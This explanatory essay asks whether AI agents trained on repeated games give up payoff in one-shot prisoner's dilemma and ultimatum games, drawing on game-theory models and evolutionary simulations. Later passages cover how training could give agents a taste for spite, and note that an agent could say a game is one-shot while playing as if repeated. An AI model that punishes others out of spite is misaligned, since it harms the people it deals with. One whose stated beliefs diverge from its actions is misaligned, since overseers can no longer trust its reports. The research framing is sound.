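# Whether AI agents trained on repeated interactions give up payoff in one-shot games

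## Single games, repeated games and what it means to maximise payoff

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's gain depends on what others choose. It distinguishes repeated games, which the same players play over several rounds, from one-shot games, which they play once. The same act can raise a player's payoff in a repeated game and lower it in a one-shot game. A customer who walks away from a bad price may get a better one from the same shopkeeper next week, but if she will never meet the seller again, she only loses the purchase. People often walk away even from one-time offers, and economists have been measuring how often for more than forty years.

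AI agents are AI systems that choose actions by themselves or on someone's behalf. They can learn from interacting with other agents or from records of what people do. It is an open question whether an agent trained in either way keeps the habits of repeated play in single games, where they lower its payoff. Answering it requires knowing exactly which acts reduce payoff in which games, and according to whom.

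### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors add that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

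| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Cooperating in this single game therefore gives up exactly one unit of payoff whatever the other player does, so defecting is the better choice. If both players reason this way, each earns 1 instead of the 4 they would have earned by both cooperating.

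People have confused the single and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma since the game was first studied. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts John Nash's comment that this result did not show that defecting would be irrational in a game played once.

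In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, here 10 units, and the second player must accept whatever the first one gives.

| Amount given | Dictator keeps | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the dictator game, a dictator who wants as much money as possible gives nothing. The ultimatum game gives the second player, called the responder, a veto. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder refuses it, both get nothing.

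| Offer to responder | If accepted (proposer, responder) | If refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working towards the first. The responder decides last. Refusing an offer brings 0, so a responder who cares only about payoff accepts any positive offer and is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of 0. A proposer who foresees this offers 1, or 0 if she expects the responder to accept it.

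*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) shows that there are other equilibria, meaning pairs of plans that neither player gains by changing alone. In one example, the responder plans to refuse anything below 4 and the proposer offers 4. But the responder's plan works only if no lower offer is made, because a responder who refused an offer of 2 would lose 2. The usual remedy is to require that each player's plan be the best one from every point in the game onwards. This condition, called subgame perfection, rules out all but the lowest offers.

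*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats refusal in this game as equivalent to carrying out a threat. Once the target of a threat has declined to give in, carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer change the target's choice. Likewise, the responder who turns down 2 units gives them up to punish the proposer, but can't improve an offer that has already been made.

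### What repetition changes

Now let there be a probability δ, the continuation probability, that after each round the same two players play another. Suppose also that both follow a policy of permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once and P in every later round, which comes to

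T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth at least as much when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the gain from a single defection. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 1/4. At that value the game lasts one and a third rounds on average, so cooperation can be the selfish choice even in a short game if the partner retaliates permanently. This retaliation is credible, unlike refusal in the single ultimatum game, because defecting is each player's best reply once each expects the other to defect.

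Raising the temptation from 5 to 6 moves the threshold to 2/5. Peysakhovich and Rand used both versions in *Habits of Virtue* to create a cooperative and an uncooperative environment before testing people in single games. The cooperative environment paired T = 5 with a continuation probability of 7/8, far above its threshold, and the uncooperative one paired T = 6 with 1/8, well below its threshold.

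When the continuation probability meets the threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but players will not necessarily reach it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 human subjects. By their seventh repeated game, subjects cooperated in the first round about 49% of the time when the continuation probability was high enough to support cooperation, and about 14% of the time when it was not. Cooperation rates varied widely around the 49% average. One reason is that the threshold formula omits S, which matters to a player who is unsure of the partner. If the partner is equally likely to punish a defection permanently or to defect from the start, the threshold becomes (T − R + P − S) / (T − S), or 2/5 with the payoffs in the table. In a treatment with the same relative payoffs and a continuation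 probability of 7/8, well above both thresholds, 86% of subjects cooperated.

Some experienced players cooperate even in single games. In the six one-shot treatments in the same data, between 5% and 42% of players cooperated in their seventh game.

When both players know which round of a long game is the last, they should both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human players do not fully follow this reasoning, though Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation near the end as a hallmark of games of known length. An AI agent that could learn exactly when its training episodes end would likewise face different incentives from one that could not.

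Repetition can make refusing a low offer payoff-maximising, just as it can for cooperation. Suppose one proposer offers a responder 2 units out of 10 in every round, and a single refusal would raise the offer to 4 from then on. Always accepting is worth 2 / (1 − δ), where δ is the continuation probability. Refusing once yields nothing in the current round and 4δ / (1 − δ) afterwards, which is at least as much whenever δ is 1/2 or more. In general, δ has to be at least the old offer divided by the new one. This assumes that the proposer responds to refusals. If the offer never changes, refusing lowers the responder's payoff however long the game lasts.

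Third parties who hear of a refusal may also make the refuser better first offers, so refusing can increase a player's total payoff even if the two original players never meet again. For this reason, experimenters who want a true one-shot game also make it anonymous. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, note that anonymity does two separate jobs: it stops partners from recognising each other in later encounters, and it stops third parties from reacting to what a player did. Refusing an offer brings no later benefit only if both conditions hold. A trading agent that meets each counterpart once still has a reputation to protect if anyone can look up its past deals. Two agents that keep meeting under stable names in a closed system have a shared future, even though nobody else observes them.

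### What people do in the single ultimatum game

Human responders depart from the payoff-maximising prediction in much the same way across a very large literature. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers offer around 40 to 50% of the sum on average, and responders almost always accept offers of that size. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. In meta-analyses, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found a mean offer of 40% over 75 results from 37 papers, and Tisserand found 42.3% over 97 observations.

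Oosterbeek and colleagues also report that responders refused 16% of offers overall. That figure can mislead because most offers are generous, so the overall rate can be modest even if responders refuse very low offers most of the time. Summaries differ on how often they refuse them. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, say only that responders "often" reject offers under 20%, which is a safer claim than near-universal refusal. Because low offers are rare, some experimenters ask responders in advance for their minimum acceptable offer.

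Generous offers in the ultimatum game are weaker evidence than refusals that a player is giving up payoff. A proposer who expects low offers to be refused may offer 40% purely out of self-interest. Given how responders actually behave, Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer at about 40% or an equal split. People give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, than they offer in the ultimatum game, so part of proposers' apparent fairness is caution. A responder already knows the offer, and refusing any positive sum loses money.

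The rates vary with how the game is set up. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, the typical offer dropped to around a third of the sum. Polachek and colleagues describe an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Responders became less likely to refuse low offers as the sums grew. An AI agent that refused a fifth of the sum, however large the sum, would therefore behave less like a person than it might seem from a single small-stakes test.

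Why people refuse at all (concern for reputation, for fairness, or plain spite) is a separate dispute, and the rates alone cannot settle it.

### Payoff, reward and utility

An agent is payoff-maximising if it chooses the act with the highest expected payoff in the game as stated. An act with a lower expected payoff is non-payoff-maximising, whether or not the agent is rational. Güth and Kocher draw the same distinction for people. In their view, the ultimatum results refute "material opportunism", the assumption that people maximise their own material payoff in every situation. They leave room for rationality in a wider sense, which allows for emotions and preferences about other people's outcomes.

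Training adjusts an AI agent to score higher on some reward, which need not be its payoff in the game. Suppose an agent is trained on how reasonable its conduct looks to human judges, and the judges like to see it turn down an insulting offer. When it refuses 1 unit out of 10, it gives up payoff but may earn the most reward. Another agent might refuse because it came out of training with a goal of its own, such as equal splits. A third might refuse because it does not believe that the game will be played only once. All three are non-payoff-maximising in the sense used here, but they would probably behave quite differently from one another if the judges, the size of the stakes or the evidence about future rounds changed.

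The case for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma holds the partner's move fixed while the player compares her options. That is a strange assumption when the partner is a near-copy running the same program on the same inputs, since both will very probably make the same move. Clifton cites the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between agents with highly correlated decision procedures is equivalent to Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so it still recommends defection. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates about the partner's move. If the two moves match with probability q, cooperating has an evidential value of 4q in the game above and defecting has 5 − 4q, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperation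 when q exceeds 5/8.

Clifton describes a construction by Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is then in equilibrium with its copy, even in a single game. Playing against a copy is an ordinary situation for AI agents, because developers can run many instances of one model. If two instances cooperate in a one-shot game, that alone does not show whether they are acting on a habit from repeated play. To test for such a habit, researchers need to pair the agent with a partner it has no reason to regard as a copy.

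### How repeated play gets into an AI agent

An agent can learn to give up payoff in one-shot games by imitating people. Most people deal mainly with the same family, colleagues and shops again and again, and an agent trained to reproduce their behaviour learns their refusals and favours too. This training doesn't use the payoffs of any particular game, so the agent isn't penalised when a refusal lowers its payoff. Polachek and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots. Several of the models they tested offered more than the human proposers in the Indian experiment, and they conjecture that this reflects training on internet text that often stresses fairness. They did not vary the training data, so the conjecture remains untested. Their models also acted only as proposers and dictators, so the study provides no direct evidence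 about refusals.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more. If it trains in a repeated game with other learning agents, and its reward is the total payoff over all rounds, refusing low offers is reinforced only where it raises later offers. The agent can discover the logic of the threshold above without human examples. But it might learn to refuse low offers only when there are later rounds to influence, or to refuse them regardless. The two policies earn the same reward as long as every training game has later rounds.

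The remaining route is human feedback, in which people compare or score an agent's behaviour and training pushes it towards what they approve of. Repeated play influences the agent through these people, whose sense of a fair deal comes from their own lives. Clifton also discusses preference inference, in which a system estimates the reward function behind a person's behaviour and then maximises the estimate. A system that watched someone refuse low offers to get better ones later might wrongly conclude that the person values punishing unfairness for its own sake, and adopt the bargaining tactic as a goal.

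Clifton's agenda frames the question in terms of the second route, asking whether training agents together will produce human-like bargaining, including "the costly punishment of those perceived to be acting unfairly". If it does, Clifton argues, experiments on human behaviour may predict what the agents do better than standard theory does, and the agents may be less able to adopt the bargaining strategies that let rational parties avoid destructive conflict. Clifton adds that the human precedent might not hold, because agents in training may have partial access to one another's internal workings, which people never had while their own habits of punishment were forming.

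## The case that habits from repeated play carry over

People who meet a stranger rarely know that they will never meet again. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, give the example of a traveller who declines to share a scarce taxi at an airport and discovers the next day that the stranger chairs the department where she has a job interview. She would have given up very little by sharing. Over many such encounters, she may do best by being generous to all strangers, even though she will never see most of them again.

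An agent trained on repeated games could acquire a similar policy for the same reason. It would cooperate and reject bad offers in games that were probably one-shot, and it would lose payoff in most of them. The policy could still earn more overall than one that treated every apparently one-shot game as one-shot. This is the most persuasive form of the view that habits carry over, because it does not require the agent to be confused or to care about fairness.

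### What a wrong guess costs

As Delton and colleagues point out, an agent that cannot reliably tell single games from repeated ones can make two kinds of error. It can cooperate in a single game and get nothing back for its generosity, or it can defect in a repeated game with a partner who would have reciprocated and lose the benefit of every later round. Because its evidence is imperfect, it can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other. Losing a relationship is usually far worse than wasting a favour, so the best policy is to accept many wasted favours to avoid losing a few relationships.

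Suppose, as an invented example, that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and that a repeated game lasts ten rounds. The player chooses between defecting in every round and playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

| Situation | Tit-for-tat earns | Defecting earns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
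| Ten rounds, partner reciprocates | 20 | 3 | +17 |
| Ten rounds, partner defects | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| One round, partner cooperates | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| One round, partner defects | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Let p be the chance that the game is repeated and q the share of partners who reciprocate. Tit-for-tat gains 17 with probability pq and loses 1 otherwise, so it pays if 17pq > 1 − pq, which simplifies to

pq > 1/18.

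If every partner reciprocates, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the chance of further rounds exceeds about 6%. If only half of them do, the chance has to exceed about 11%. A formula in the supplement to Delton and colleagues' paper gives the same threshold when repeated games have a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round, and so last ten rounds on average.

The threshold depends heavily on how long repeated games last. Compared with defecting, cooperating costs the player c in the first round whatever happens. It brings the net benefit b − c in each of the n − 1 later rounds, but only if those rounds take place and the partner reciprocates. Cooperation therefore pays if

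pq(n − 1)(b − c) > c.

With the same costs and benefits, pq has to exceed 1/2 if repeated games last two rounds, but only 1/198 if they last a hundred.

### Agents that evolve under uncertainty

Delton and colleagues used simulations to test whether natural selection would produce such a policy. Each simulation had 500 agents and ran for 10,000 generations. In every generation, the program paired the agents at random and gave each pair either a single prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one. The agents did not know which kind they were playing, but each saw a numerical cue that tended to be higher in repeated games. The cues followed two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of game, so a middling value could come from either. An agent then played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents that earned more left more offspring, which inherited their parent's settings with occasional small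 mutations.

In one version, the agents' motivation evolved but their way of forming beliefs was fixed. They used Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence) to combine the cue with perfect knowledge of how common single games were, and believed whichever was more likely, a single game or a repeated one. Their motivation was the probability that they would cooperate in a game they believed to be single. It started close to zero, as standard theory recommends.

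The main results come from simulations in which half the games were one-shot, cooperation returned three times its cost, and the centres of the two cue curves were two standard deviations apart. Agents that believed a game was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they believed were one-shot when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96% when repeated games averaged ten. With the curves three standard deviations apart, such beliefs were wrong only 7% of the time, and agents cooperated in 47% of these games when repeated games averaged ten rounds. The lower rate is probably because cooperation was barely worthwhile in that setting, since a 7% chance that the game was repeated is just above the break-even chance of 1/18, or about 5.6%.

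In the other version, agents always acted on their beliefs and defected whenever they believed a game was single. Selection acted on the belief threshold, the cue value above which an agent believed a game was repeated. The threshold started where the two kinds of error were equally common. Selection then lowered it until agents cooperated in about 60% of single games and defected in only about 1% of repeated ones. They cooperated in single games only because they needed strong evidence to believe that a game was single.

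The distinction affects how an agent's behaviour can be changed. Strong evidence that a game is one-shot would stop an agent with a low belief threshold from cooperating, but it would not change an agent that cooperates even in games it already believes are one-shot.

Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each version. They varied the benefit of cooperation from 1.5 to 10 times its cost, the average length of repeated games from 2 to 100 rounds, and the share of single games from 10% to 90%. How easily agents could tell the games apart had little effect on one-shot cooperation, accounting for about 1% of the variation in one version and 0.5% in the other. The continuation probability, which sets the average length of repeated games, accounted for about a third of the variation when motivation evolved. In a further 6,000 simulations, agents defected by accident one time in twenty,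 and the cooperative strategy never forgave a defection. One-shot cooperation still evolved, and dropped substantially only where 90% of games were single. It failed to evolve mainly where repeated games were so short, and the benefits so small, that agents did not gain by cooperating even in repeated games.

### Refusing an offer when the game may continue

The simulations cover only cooperation, but the same reasoning applies to refusing a low offer. Suppose a responder is offered 2 units out of 10. If the game is repeated, nine more rounds follow, and refusing now would raise the offer in each of them from 2 to 5. Refusing gives up 2 units for certain and gains 9 × 3 = 27 if the game is repeated. If p is the probability of repetition, refusing has the higher expected payoff when 27p > 2, so p has to exceed 2/27, or about 7%. If only half of proposers would raise their offers after a refusal,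 p has to be twice as high.

These numbers are also an illustration, since nobody has measured how much a typical refusal raises later offers. They do have an interesting consequence. If a refusal always raises later offers to 5, the threshold climbs steeply with the size of the offer refused:

| Offer refused | Gain over nine later rounds | Refusing pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1/36 (3%) |
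| 2 | 27 | 2/27 (7%) |
| 3 | 18 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 4 | 9 | 4/9 (44%) |

A responder who thinks there is a 10% chance of meeting the proposer again should refuse offers of 1 or 2 and accept 3 or 4. Human responders show roughly this pattern in single games, often refusing very low offers and hardly ever refusing nearly equal ones. The calculation also implies that responders should refuse less often when the sum at stake is much larger than any they expect to share later, as Andersen and colleagues found in Northeast India. Neither match is strong evidence, because a responder who dislikes unfairness, but dislikes losing a lot of money more, would behave in much the same way.

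### When others learn what a responder accepted

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models a case in which responders can gain from refusing an offer because other players find out what they have accepted in the past. Players sometimes propose and sometimes respond, and the same two players need not meet more than once. Each player has a fixed offer and a fixed minimum it will accept, and strategies that earn more become more common.

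A simplified version of the game allows only a high offer and a low one. Three kinds of player matter: low players, who offer little and accept anything; fair players, who offer the high amount and refuse the low one; and soft players, who offer the high amount but would accept the low one. If nobody knows anything about anyone's past deals, fair and soft players earn the same in each other's company, because nobody makes a low offer for them to accept or refuse. Their numbers therefore drift at random. When soft players become common enough, low players can exploit them, and low players always take over in the end.

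A little information about what other players will accept changes the outcome. Nowak and colleagues assume that players who normally make high offers will, on average, offer slightly less to someone who is willing to accept less. Soft players then earn less than fair ones, which stops the drift. The population ends up either all low or all fair, depending on where it starts. With random disturbances, the fair strategy prevails in the long run. For example, suppose the sum is 10, a high offer is 4, a low offer is 2, and a reputation for accepting little reduces the high offer by 1 on average. In a population of only low and fair players, the fair ones take over if they make up more than 30% at the start.

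The full model, in which offers and minimum acceptable offers can take any value, gives similar results. Without information on past deals, players evolve to offer almost nothing and accept almost anything. Fairness evolves when proposers can sometimes learn the lowest offer a responder has accepted before.

Reputation alone does not explain why anyone would refuse an offer when no one will hear of it. Uncertainty may explain this too. Delton and colleagues suggest that the argument about mistaking a repeated game for a single one applies equally to secrecy. A person who believes that nobody is watching may be wrong, and may lose much more by being caught than by being generous once.

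### Rules that pay and acts that do not

Another explanation is that people adopt rules of conduct and do not reconsider them in each case. The game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, defines act rationality as choosing the best act in every situation. Rule rationality means having, for each kind of situation, the rule that works best on the whole, even though following it will sometimes lead to the wrong act. In his view, act rationality is deliberate and conscious, whereas people acquire rules through evolution and learning and mostly follow them without thinking.

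Act rationality recommends accepting an offer of $20 out of $100. Aumann states the competing rule as "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!" and thinks that feelings such as pride, insult and the desire for revenge lead people to follow it. He rejects reputation as an explanation for refusals in the experiments, because the players are strangers who interact only once. But reputation may well be why the rule benefits people in the rest of life. On this account, a responder can be certain that the game is anonymous and played only once and still refuse, because the insult feels the same.

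Whether a rule is the best one depends on the alternatives and on how hard they are to apply. "Refuse insulting offers, except in single anonymous games" would earn more than the rule without the exception if the person could recognise such games easily and reliably. Aumann's account is therefore most convincing for situations that are rare or hard to recognise. The exception may also have a strategic disadvantage. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) studies players who apply one rule of thumb to several different games, and attributes the strategic advantage of doing so to the possibility that opponents observe the rule. A negotiator known to refuse every insulting offer may receive fewer of them than one who makes exceptions.

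More specifically, the social heuristics hypothesis holds that people turn behaviour that usually works well for them into a default, and apply it even in unusual situations unless they stop to deliberate. Someone who usually benefits from cooperating would cooperate on impulse with an anonymous stranger, but might defect after thinking it over. The hypothesis implies that experience of repeated games should carry over to one-shot games, which Peysakhovich and Rand tested in *Habits of Virtue*, and that time pressure should make people act more in line with their habits. Uncertainty about meeting again does not by itself imply that deliberation will make a difference, because a person who thinks carefully and concludes that there is still a 10% chance of meeting again should cooperate just as before.

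### Strategies that the simulations left out

Within months, McNally and Tanner (2011) published the first criticism of the simulations, in *Flexible strategies, forgiveness, and the evolution of generosity in one-shot encounters*. They praised the novelty of the hypothesis but objected to the narrow choice of strategies. An agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting. A more flexible agent could defect at first and start cooperating once it found that the game was continuing.

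With the numbers above, an agent that defects once against a tit-for-tat partner and then always cooperates earns 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second when the partner retaliates, and earns 2 in each of the remaining eight. Its total is 18, compared with 20 for an agent that cooperates from the start. It therefore loses 2 instead of 17 by mistaking a repeated game for a single one, and still gains 1 by defecting in a single game. Even if all partners play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round gives a higher expected payoff only if p exceeds 1/3, up from 1/18.

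In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that such a strategy would weaken selection for initial cooperation but argued that selection would still favour it. With these payoffs, that depends on p. An agent that estimated a 16% chance of repetition, as in their main example, would do better to defect first and make amends later. They also argued that hesitant agents could not represent human behaviour, because people are often generous on the first move. But the simulations were meant to show that selection produces this generosity, and leaving out strategies that lack it makes that result much easier to obtain.

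The original threshold is about right if partners retaliate permanently, because an agent can never repair the damage from an early defection. If partners forgive easily, a cautious agent can wait and see without losing much.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, rebuilt the model and tested it with different sets of strategies. With tit-for-tat and permanent defection, he found the same high rates of one-shot cooperation as the original. The rates fell when he replaced permanent defection with a strategy that defects once and then repents. One-shot cooperation virtually disappeared when he combined a more selective repentant strategy with a small minority of agents that retaliated only after two defections in a row. Agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game was repeated.

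An agent can defect once without being punished if its partner overlooks a single defection. Over ten rounds with such a partner, an agent that defects once and then cooperates earns 3 + 9 × 2 = 21, one more than an agent that cooperates throughout. The selective repentant strategy also permanently stops cooperating with anyone who retaliates, so tit-for-tat players lose payoff by punishing it.

Zefferman also analysed 250 combinations of benefit, game length and share of single games in which the agents had no cue. He counted how often initial cooperation was risk-dominant, meaning that a population subject to random change would spend most of its time in that state in the long run. It was risk-dominant in 65% of the combinations when the only alternative was permanent defection, in 42% when the only alternative was to defect once and then repent, and in none when both the selective repentant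 strategy and the more forgiving one were present. He concludes that repeated play can sustain many patterns of behaviour, and that people have therefore evolved to learn the norms of the group they grow up in.

Delton and Krasnow replied that these results agree with their model. In the populations where one-shot cooperation disappears, defecting in the first round is the best choice even for an agent that is certain of a long relationship. Such an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter, so it has no reason to guard against that mistake. They added that they set out to explain what follows once cooperation has evolved in repeated games, not why it evolves.

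This answers the charge of inconsistency but narrows the claim, because an uncertain agent opens a single game with whatever first move pays best in repeated ones, and that may be cooperation or defection. Even in repeated games, *Super-additive cooperation* finds, repetition alone does not reliably support cooperation when players can choose how much to cooperate. Most real bargaining gives players this choice, since a negotiator can always offer slightly less.

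### An effect that may be no bias at all

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) make two criticisms in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. They first dispute the idea that evolution has given people a special bias towards treating strangers as future partners. When the model specifies the agents' psychology precisely enough to determine what selection favours, they find that the agents behave exactly as an unbiased rational agent would.

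A rough calculation supports this for the world in which half the games are single, the cue curves lie two standard deviations apart and repeated games average ten rounds. If nearly all its partners reciprocate, an unbiased agent that cooperates whenever the cue implies a chance of repetition above 1/18 will cooperate in about 66% of single games and defect in just under 1% of repeated ones. For the agents with the evolved belief threshold, the rates were about 60% and 1%.

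An unbiased agent of this kind has no preference for cooperation that could carry over into one-shot games. Its policy could still lose payoff later if it stays fixed while the environment changes. If the agent's belief threshold was ideal when half of all games were repeated, and now none are, the agent will keep giving up payoff by cooperating in well over half its games until something adjusts the threshold.

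Zimmermann and Efferson's other criticism is that the effect depends on agents that cannot react to new information about how long a relationship will last. When they allowed agents to adjust, one-shot reciprocity no longer reliably evolved. The refusal example shows why. A responder who is offered 2 units can accept, see whether there is another round, and refuse then. If the game lasts ten rounds, she earns 2 + 0 + 8 × 5 = 42 this way and 9 × 5 = 45 by refusing immediately. Refusing immediately therefore gains her 3 in a repeated game but loses her 2 in a single one, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 2/5. The earlier threshold of 2/27 assumed that she had to refuse in the first round or not at all. It would still apply if accepting one bad offer permanently gave her a reputation for accepting them.

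### Which assumptions hold for a trained AI agent

A developer or user can tell an AI agent that a game will be played only once, which is information people did not have as they evolved. Whether the agent should act on that statement depends on how far it can trust it. With the payoffs used above and partners who all reciprocate, an agent should cooperate only if it sees more than a 1 in 18 chance that the statement is false. If the alternative to a single game is a relationship of a hundred rounds, that threshold falls to 1 in 198. An agent with reason to suspect a test or a careless description of the rules could therefore keep cooperating without any bias. But if its training included many single games with truthful labels, the label would be a far better cue than any the simulated agents had, and training would reward the agent for using it.

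At least 10% of the games in every population that Delton and colleagues simulated were one-shot, so selection could always act against wasted favours. An agent trained only on repeated games has had no such correction, and the calculation of the payoff lost to each kind of error does not predict how it would behave in a one-shot game.

Telling an agent that a game is one-shot may also fail to change how it plays, as seems to happen with people. Experimenters routinely tell subjects that they will play only once, and most subjects say they believe it. Delton and colleagues argue that what people say they believe can differ from the unconscious assessment that governs their behaviour. They cite experiments in which people became more selfish when a procedure visibly guaranteed their anonymity, but not when they were merely promised it, and others in which a drawing of eyes made people more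 generous. Zimmermann and Efferson see the experiments with such cues as a problem for the theory, since a picture of eyes doesn't affect payoffs and so shouldn't sway an unbiased agent. Either way, an AI agent could correctly say that a game is one-shot and still play as if it were repeated, so researchers have to look at its moves as well as its answers.

The objection about adjusting to new information is stronger for AI agents than for the simulated ones. An agent that can read the record of an interaction can accept a poor first offer and start refusing if a second one arrives. If early concessions are easy to reverse in training, the agent should learn to wait. It should learn to be tough from the start if its training partners remember every concession, and generous from the start if they never forgive a defection. Zefferman's simulations suggest that the mix of partners in training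 could matter as much as the number of rounds, and that some mixes would teach an agent to defect first.

The assumption about reputation may hold better for AI agents than for people. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, so a counterparty that learns the lowest price one copy accepted has learned something about all of them. Even if each copy plays each partner only once and remembers nothing, a low offer that one copy accepts can lead to low offers for the others later. The proposers in Nowak and colleagues' model used information about past deals in this way. A refusal can therefore raise the copies' total payoff even though it lowers the payoff of the copy that refuses.

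## The case that training produces a taste for fairness or spite

A responder who refuses low offers only to get better ones later has no reason to refuse once she is certain that the game won't be repeated and that nobody will hear of it. A responder who hates unfair treatment, or who enjoys seeing a greedy proposer get nothing, still has a reason to refuse. If training gives an AI agent either taste, the agent will keep refusing low offers even when it knows that the game is one-shot and that nobody will find out.

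Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Their definition includes agents that value harming others in general, only a particular group, or only those who have wronged them. It excludes agents that punish purely to deter.

A simple model of spite subtracts s times the other player's payoff from the agent's own. A responder offered 2 units out of 10 then values accepting at 2 − 8s and refusing at 0, so it refuses if s exceeds 1/4. This calculation does not depend on later rounds or onlookers.

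Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could produce spite. Spite could work as a commitment device, it could be a direct proxy for reward, the agent could pick it up from people by inference or imitation, or it could come from some other failure of generalisation. Macé and colleagues report no experiments on these hypotheses.

### A taste that others can see

Proposers have a reason to offer more to an agent they know hates unfair offers. Economists study this effect with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992. In this approach selection acts on preferences, whereas in ordinary evolutionary game theory it acts directly on behaviour. Players choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but only their material payoff determines how many successors they have. A taste for revenge can therefore spread only through its effect on material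 payoffs.

Suppose a proposer can offer either 5 or 1 out of 10, and a vengeful responder refuses 1. Huck and Oechssler (1998) point out in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* that Güth and Yaari assumed players recognise each other's preferences. Under that assumption, proposers offer 5 to vengeful responders and 1 to everyone else, so vengeful responders earn 4 more units per deal. If nobody can recognise vengeful responders and they are rare, proposers offer everyone 1, and a vengeful responder loses 1 unit each time by refusing. If a share v of proposers can recognise them, vengeful responders earn 5v on average and the others earn 1, so vengeful responders earn more when v exceeds 1/5.

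Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, also find across the literature that the preferences selection favours depend on whether players can see each other's preferences. Selection favours pure self-interest when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When players know each other's preferences, self-interest is unstable in nearly all games.

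The taste that replaces it may be kind or spiteful, depending on the game. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, discuss a family of games that includes a simple market. Two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. For this market, the formula they take from earlier work gives a stable weight of −1/3 on the other firm's profit. If each firm knows what the other wants, a firm's own profit is as follows:

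| | Other firm selfish | Other firm spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| **Spiteful** | 17.3 | 13.5 |

Two selfish firms produce 4 units each. A spiteful firm facing a selfish one produces 4.8, because it also values the damage that a lower price does to its rival. The selfish firm foresees this and cuts its output to 3.6, which leaves the spiteful firm with higher profits than if it were selfish. Spite also raises a firm's profits when its rival is spiteful, although two spiteful firms earn less than two selfish ones. In games where a player's effort helps the other player, the same mechanism favours altruism.

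If the selfish firm cannot see its rival's taste for spite and keeps producing 4, the spiteful firm prefers to produce about 4.7. It then earns 15.6, less than the 16 it would have earned without that taste.

Spite works as a commitment device only against partners who adjust to it, and partners can refuse to. A selfish firm that commits to always producing 4 units earns 13.3 against the spiteful firm, slightly more than it earns by cutting back. When DiGiovanni and colleagues allow such fixed actions to compete with tastes, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcomes.

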